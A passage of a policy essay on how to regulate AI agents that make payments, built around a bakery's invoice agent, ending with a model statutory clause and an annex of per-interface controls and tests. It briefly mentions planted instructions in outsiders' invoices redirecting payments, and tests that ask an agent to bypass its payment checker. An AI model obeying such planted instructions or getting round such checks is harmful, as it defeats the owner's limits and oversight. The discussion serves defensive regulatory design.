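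Whether testing is worth the cost depends on how much the duty costs. Suppose the duty is a $2,000 audit. Auditing all 600 screen agents costs $1.2 million and misses 20 agents with the payment power. Testing all 1,000 agents and auditing the 80 with that power costs between $360,000 and $610,000, and misses none if the tests are accurate. If the duty is only a $50 registration form, registering the screen agents is cheaper, at $30,000, than testing all 1,000 agents and registering the 80, which costs at least $204,000.

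A test result can also go out of date within hours. If the bakery's owner gives her agent a new bank login after the test, the agent gains a power the regulator has no record of.

### Wider definitions and cheap categories

A legislator who prefers interface categories could write a wider definition that covers any agent able to act through a screen, whatever else it can do. This would follow the FCC's reasoning on soundboards, that adding a live operator didn't remove the recorded voice. A developer couldn't then avoid the law by adding an API and would have to remove screen control.

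The wider definition would cover many more agents, though. Suppose that, before anyone switches, 300 of the 400 API agents can fall back on a screen when an API fails, including 15 of the 20 with the payment power. The law would then cover 900 agents, including 75 of the 80 with the payment power. That is more of the 80 than the original law covered, but only one in twelve covered agents would have the power. The legislature could instead drop the category and audit all 1,000 agents. This would mean auditing about 11% more agents, but it would cover all 80 and developers would gain nothing by switching.

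Courts would also have to decide what counts as acting through a screen. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 each took screenshots but pressed the buttons through accessibility commands in about 30% of the tasks where they used the visual tools. Removing those commands lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.8 points. The law could count pressing a button by any technical method, but not looking at the screen. It would then cover accessibility commands and be harder to avoid.

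The better argument for categories is that they can be easy to enforce. An inspector can often check a product's list of tools for a mouse and keyboard without running the agent. Requiring a $50 registration form for 540 agents that can't make irreversible payments does little harm, and few developers would rebuild a product to avoid it. A $2,000 audit would waste far more money on those agents and give developers a much stronger reason to switch interfaces.

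## Ways to write the rule, with and without interface categories

A legislature that wants to stop agents from making wrong payments can set one duty that applies regardless of interface, write separate rules for each interface, classify agents by some other feature, or combine an interface-neutral duty with technical standards for each interface.

The bakery's agent is a good test of these designs because it uses several interfaces. Suppose a software company supplies it. The agent normally pays through the bank's API, but clicks through the bank's website when the API is down. At the end of each month, it writes a program that produces a payment file. One day it misreads the mill's invoice and tries to pay €18,400 instead of €1,840.

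| Design | What triggers the duty | Who must do what | Proof a regulator would ask for | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral duty alone | The agent can make payments | The supplier and the bakery take reasonable care | Risk assessments, tests and logs, usually after a loss | Nobody knows in advance how much care is enough |
| A class for each interface | The agent uses an API, a screen, code or a robot | The supplier follows separate rules for each | A list of the agent's tools and a log of which ones it used | Uneven protection, and switching to avoid the stricter rules |
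| Classes based on another feature | The agent's autonomy, its authority or the severity of its effects | The supplier and the bakery owe more at higher levels | Records of approvals, permissions and possible losses | Disputes about the level, which can change between payments |
| Neutral duty with technical standards | The agent can make payments | The supplier enforces the bakery's limits by a listed method or an equally good one | Test results for every interface the agent can use | Standards that arrive late or favour the companies that wrote them |

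### A neutral duty on its own

The simplest statute would require anyone who supplies or uses an agent to take reasonable care to prevent wrong payments. It would cover the €18,400 payment whichever interface the agent used, even if the agent phoned a clerk and asked him to make the transfer.

However, like any general standard, it would leave the supplier guessing what a court would accept. For example, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a cybersecurity law for hardware and software products, requires an "appropriate level of cybersecurity". *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that such general wording gives engineers very little guidance until standards fill in the details.

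A legislature could make the neutral duty more precise, for example by requiring the owner to confirm any payment over €1,000. She would then have a chance to notice the extra zero. But if the rule required only confirmation, the supplier could comply either by showing her the payee and amount of each payment or by giving her a single button that approves forty payments at once.

### A legal class for each interface

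A statute with interface classes might have a chapter for each one. Agents that call APIs would need a token with a spending cap, and agents that control screens would need a person to confirm every payment. Agents that execute code would have to run in a sandbox, and robots would need a force limit.

The bakery's agent would then have protection that varied from day to day. On Monday the token's cap would block the €18,400 payment. On Tuesday, with the API down, the same mistake would reach a confirmation page, and stopping it would depend on how carefully the owner read the page. If the month-end program drove a browser, the supplier and the regulator could also disagree about whether the chapter on screens applied.

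Categories of this kind can work inside a single product. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how Tencent sets permissions for its coding agent, CodeBuddy. By default, the agent can read files without asking. It needs approval to edit them, and the approval lasts for one session. Approval to run a shell command can be permanent for a particular project or command.

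Even there, the type of tool isn't enough to judge risk. A developer might approve a command that downloads a page of documentation, and the agent might later propose a similar command that also writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can then ask for approval again. Tencent can also change the defaults much faster than a legislature could amend a statute.

### Classes based on autonomy

In *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, written for interface, a European think tank, Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025) propose five levels of autonomy to help courts decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. At levels 1 and 2, the agent performs narrow tasks under close supervision, and liability stays largely with the user. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility begins to move to the companies that develop the agent or build it into other systems. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human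 involvement, and those companies bear more of the liability.

The idea comes from British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of a car isn't criminally liable for how it drives while it is driving itself. Responsibility moves to the company behind the system. Soder and colleagues argue that people who have no effective control over a machine shouldn't be blamed for what it does.

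If the bakery's owner approved each payment, she would probably bear most of the loss from the €18,400 mistake. If the agent paid suppliers under a standing order, the software company would bear more of the loss.

This division is fairly easy to make for a car, because the self-driving system is either on or off. It is harder for the bakery's agent, which might need approval for payments over €1,000 but not for smaller ones, and the owner could change that setting in seconds. Regulators also don't agree on a scale. Britain's regulators describe five levels of autonomy, while IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement.

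Autonomy levels would also give the software company a reason to add an "Approve" button just to keep liability with the bakery. IMDA suggests detecting approvals given with little checking by tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. Suppose the owner approves 200 payments in a month, rejects none and spends two seconds on each. She may have stopped checking, or the agent may have made no mistakes. A regulator could find out which by including a few deliberately wrong payments in a trial.

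Autonomy is also only part of the risk. IMDA lists it as a factor in how likely an error is, and lists the range and reversibility of an agent's actions as factors in how serious it is. An unsupervised agent that sorts recipes is more autonomous than one that can empty the bakery's account after a single click, but it can do less harm. Autonomy levels are therefore more useful for dividing losses, the proposal's main purpose, than for deciding which agents need safeguards.

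### Classes based on authority over decisions

China's Implementation Opinions on AI agents, which three government agencies issued on 8 May 2026, classify decisions rather than agents. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the Opinions distinguish decisions only the user can make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent can make alone. Users keep the right to know what the agent decides and to have the final say.

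At the bakery, the rule might allow only the owner to take out a loan. It might require the agent to get her authorisation before paying a new supplier, but let it pay the mill up to €2,000 without asking. This approach suits an agent that does many jobs, because the agent can face all three kinds of decision in a morning without moving into another legal class. Switching from the API to the screen wouldn't change who had to decide.

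The Opinions are policy guidance, so they are a weaker precedent than a statute. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them "implementation guidelines", and Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls them "high-level opinions". In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official describes them as a measure for carrying out the central government's wider "AI+" policy.

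The item on decisions doesn't list which decisions belong in each group or set a penalty for getting it wrong. Binding duties would have to come from other laws or mandatory standards, which the Opinions support in healthcare, transport, media and public security. More detailed rules may already be arriving. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, lists agents among three areas of regulatory development in China in July 2026.

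Another item in the Opinions calls for stricter oversight based on an agent's setting and potential impact. In sensitive sectors, agencies can require companies to file information, test their agents and recall faulty ones. For everyday office work, the Opinions rely more on self-assessment and industry rules. The bakery's agent could fit either description, since it does office work but also moves money through a bank. The Opinions cover interfaces in a separate item, which calls for technical standards on how agents connect to software tools, applications and hardware.

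A law based on authority would have to specify how detailed an authorisation must be. Otherwise the owner could tap "Allow all payments" on the day she installed the agent and never approve an individual payment. Her right to the final say would also be of little use once the agent had made an irreversible payment.

IMDA describes a much narrower authorisation at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent to run its payroll. Each month, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that lists the records the agent can use and the maximum total it can transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never receives the salaries or bank account numbers. The description comes from the company and includes no failure rate, but it shows that an authorisation can be specific enough for a machine to enforce.

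### Classes based on severity and reversibility

Dayos, a business software company, sorts its agent's work by what could go wrong. Before its agent began handling internal IT requests, the company scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. IMDA reports the resulting tiers:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
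|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Complete them after the user confirms, with audits of a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Changes to accounting categories, failed API connections | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, release of new software | Nothing |

A law could use similar tiers for payments, and they would be hard to avoid by changing interfaces. But reversibility is harder to judge than the table suggests. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible. If the agent reset a password for a thief, the company could lock him out later, but he would still know what was in the emails he had read. An audit might not find the mistake for two weeks.

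*AI Agents Under EU Law* describes a different approach, from guidance that Spain's data protection authority issued in February 2026. An agent needs human oversight if it reads untrusted material, has access to sensitive data and takes actions that affect people. Such an agent is especially exposed to planted instructions. The bakery's agent meets all three conditions on any interface, since it reads invoices from outsiders, sees account details and pays people. This test is simpler than scoring severity, but many useful agents would meet it, including some that could do little damage.

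### A neutral duty with technical standards

The remaining design states the duty without referring to the interface and covers interfaces in the standards, much as accessibility law separates a neutral criterion from the techniques that meet it. Singapore's framework is similar in structure but voluntary. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government's launch statement, describes the framework as guidance for organisations that use agents.

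IMDA recommends system-enforced limits over instructions that the model might ignore. It suggests that tools accept only strictly formatted inputs, that agents connect only to approved MCP servers, that programs run in a sandbox, and that users be able to take over when a page asks for a password. The guidance treats control of a computer and browser as greatly widening what an agent can do, but it doesn't put such agents in a class with separate duties.

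Tests by Google and the Singapore government show why standards need to consider the interface. One agent copied chatbots' replies from screenshots and had difficulty reproducing the longer ones accurately. An API would have delivered the text directly. A standard for screen-controlling payment agents should therefore test whether these agents copy long account numbers correctly. Another agent, which helped people apply for social assistance, often included personal details that the application didn't need. An API wouldn't have prevented that mistake of judgement.

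In the United States, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support technical standards, open-source protocols and research on agents' security and identity. No statute would make these standards binding on agents generally. NIST asked for comments on security by 9 March and on identity and authorisation by 2 April. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the initiative has to address how agents prove their identity, how narrow their permissions should be and how companies should record agents' actions. These questions apply to every interface, but the answers may differ because a bank's website can't check an agent's token the way its API can.

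### An inventory of what the agent can do

*AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that suppliers should begin with a complete list of an agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it can affect. It finds that EU duties depend on these facts rather than on the agent's internal architecture. For example, an agent that processes invoices comes under data protection law if it handles personal data, and becomes high-risk under the AI Act if it also assesses people's creditworthiness.

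To make the inventory, the supplier asks whether each tool processes personal data, connects to a product such as a smart meter, publishes or moderates material on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector. The answers show which laws the supplier has to consider.

These questions are easy to answer for a bank API that only makes payments. It handles some personal data and operates in a regulated sector, but it doesn't publish anything or connect to a smart meter. If the agent uses a mouse, the answers depend on which websites it can open, and with unrestricted access all four could be yes. An agent that writes code can make tools that weren't in the inventory.

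A complete inventory is therefore realistic only if the supplier first restricts the agent. The supplier could limit the agent's mouse to the bank's payment pages and block programs from contacting any outside service except an approved one. The inventory would then work as a list of permitted actions, and a regulator could test it by asking the agent to do something not on the list.

### A model clause for the invoice agent

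A statute on payment agents could use this clause:

> 1. This section applies to an AI agent that a company supplies to others and that can cause a payment, including through a file, a document or a person acting on its instructions. Advising a user who then makes the payment herself does not count as causing a payment.
> 2. Before the agent makes payments, its user must set a maximum per payment, a daily maximum and a list of permitted payees. The daily maximum covers all the agent's payments, by any means.
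> 3. The supplier must ensure that a control outside the AI model checks every payment against these limits and stops any that breaches them.
> 4. The supplier must keep a current list of the actions the agent can take. It must test the control before supplying the agent and after any significant change to the model, its tools or its permissions.
> 5. A regulator or court must presume that a supplier complies with subsection 3 if the supplier follows the technical annex for every interface the agent can use. The supplier may use another method if it proves that the method works at least as well.
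> 6. The regulator must publish the annex free of charge and review it every year. It may immediately suspend any method that proves unsafe.

The annex would contain the details for each interface:

| Interface | Accepted control | Record to keep | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | A token or separate server enforces the limits before the bank accepts the request | The request, the token's identity and the bank's reply | Send several requests at once that together exceed the daily maximum |
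| Screen control | A separate program reads the payee and amount on the confirmation page and blocks the final click if they breach the limits or it can't read them | A picture of the confirmation page, with unrelated information hidden | Change one digit of the account number and move the "Confirm" button |
| Code execution | The agent's programs have no bank password and pass every payment file to a separate checker | The program, the file and the checker's decision | Hide a bank password in a folder and ask the agent to bypass the checker |
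| Robotic control | The cheque printer checks the payee and amount before it prints | A picture of each cheque | Give the robot an invoice with an altered amount |

Suppose the owner allows up to €2,000 per payment and €5,000 per day. On every interface, the control would let through the correct payment of €1,840 and stop the one for €18,400. It would also stop the agent if a planted instruction replaced the mill's account number with a thief's.

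The daily maximum has to cover all interfaces together. If each interface had its own limit, the agent could pay €5,000 through the API, another €5,000 on the screen and another €5,000 through a payment file. The supplier therefore needs one running total that all the controls can check.

Some mistakes would still get through, such as paying €1,840 to the dairy instead of the mill if both were on the list, or paying the mill twice. The annex could require a check for duplicates, as American rules already do for brokers' share orders. Otherwise the clause mainly limits how much the bakery can lose in a day.

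The bank could also enforce the limits, which would be safest if it offered suitable tokens. The clause still puts the duty on the supplier, because a customer may have accounts at several banks and no single bank would know the daily total. An owner who built her own agent would owe no duties under the clause and would have to rely on the bank's limits.

To check compliance, a regulator would ask the supplier for its list of actions, its test results and a sample of records. The regulator could also repeat the tests with a dummy account. It wouldn't need to decide which interface was the agent's main one, because the supplier has to pass the tests for every interface the agent can use.

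### Whether standards bodies can be trusted with the details

Critics of this design can point to Europe, where standards have lagged behind the law. The Cyber Resilience Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, but many of the standards that would make its general requirements testable aren't due until six weeks before that, on 30 October. *AI Agents Under EU Law* estimates that official recognition of a standard will take another 6 to 12 months after publication. Until then, following the standard doesn't give companies a legal presumption that they comply.

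Standards bodies can also decide that a technology is too new to standardise. ETSI, a European standards organisation, left browsers with AI agents out of its draft browser standard because there was too little experience with them and the technology was still changing. The AI Act's draft standards, as of early 2026, also didn't cover agents that delegate work to other agents, accumulate memory over many sessions or find new tools while running.

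The model clause reduces the damage from such delays because a regulator can enforce its limits without an annex. A payment of €18,400 breaches a €2,000 limit whether or not a committee has agreed on a test. The presumption in subsection 5 applies only to the control over payments, so a supplier couldn't use it to excuse a risk that the annex doesn't address.

The regulator could publish an interim annex itself. Singapore's IMDA published its framework in January 2026 and a revision in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The revision added advice on choosing between limits in the system and instructions to the model. IMDA could move quickly partly because the framework is voluntary. A binding annex would need a longer consultation, but the regulator could still suspend an unsafe method immediately.

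Industry's influence is harder to avoid. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists "industry-led development of agent standards" among the initiative's main aims. In most of Singapore's case studies, companies describe their own products. These companies know how agents work and what controls are practical, so a committee without them would probably write worse tests. But a bank could push for a standard that accepts only its own kind of token, or a large developer could propose tests that only its product passes.

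Subsection 5 lets smaller companies use another method if they can prove that it works equally well. That proof must be affordable, so the regulator should publish its test software and provide dummy accounts. It should also pay for small businesses and consumer groups to take part in drafting. The legislature should decide who bears a loss and whether users can waive the limits, because these are political choices rather than technical ones.

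Weak accountability is a serious objection when standards have legal effects. As of early 2026, most of the main draft standards for the AI Act were confidential, so *AI Agents Under EU Law* could discuss them only in general terms. ETSI, by contrast, has published its drafts on product cybersecurity for comment. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public must have access to harmonised standards, which can create a presumption of compliance, because they are part of EU law.

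The regulator should therefore adopt the annex under its own name, publish its reasons and defend them in court. Companies could still write the first draft. If the bakery lost money because an accepted control was defective, it could then challenge the regulator's decision to keep that control on the list.

### When an interface belongs in the statute

Even with an annex available, a legislature may have good reason to name an interface in the statute. It should do so only if the interface makes a measured difference to risk, has a stable definition, is hard to switch away from and needs a distinct remedy.

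The difference in risk should come from a fair test and last for more than one generation of models. Suppose researchers give one agent 10,000 invoices on each interface, with the same permissions and controls, and it makes 40 wrong payments on the screen and 10 through the API. If the average wrong payment is €1,840 and the bakery recovers nothing, the 30 extra mistakes cost €55,200, or €5.52 for each payment made on the screen. A confirmation that costs 50 cents of the owner's time would be worthwhile if it caught at least a tenth of those extra mistakes. But if the next model makes only 11 mistakes on the screen and 10 through the API, the extra cost falls to about 18 cents per payment, which is less than a compulsory confirmation would cost.

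A definition is stable if two inspectors would apply it the same way, even after the developer redesigned the agent. "Machinery with moving parts" comes close to this standard, but "screen control" doesn't yet, because an agent can press a button through accessibility data without looking at the screen.

A developer might move an agent out of the regulated category by switching its interface, without making the agent any safer. Developers can often replace mouse clicks with another kind of command, whereas a manufacturer can't easily replace a robot arm with software if the customer needs boxes lifted.

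A remedy is distinct if it makes sense for only one interface. An emergency stop protects people near a robot, and a law that requires a bank to provide an API has to tell the bank to build one. But a limit on payments can apply to every interface, even though suppliers need different methods to enforce it.

Machinery meets all four conditions for rules against physical injury. The EU's API requirement for banks has a clear remedy and a reasonably stable definition, but legislators lacked good figures on whether APIs reduced fraud. Their stronger argument was that an API allows narrower access. A legislature could reasonably accept that argument for requiring an API, but ask for measured evidence before imposing extra duties on every agent that uses a screen.

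If a legislature names an interface, it should require the regulator to repeat the risk tests every two years and publish the results. The statute could let the regulator suspend the extra duty when the difference in risk disappears, while the general limits on payments stay in force. An automatic expiry date would be riskier, because users could lose their protection if the legislature was too busy to renew it.
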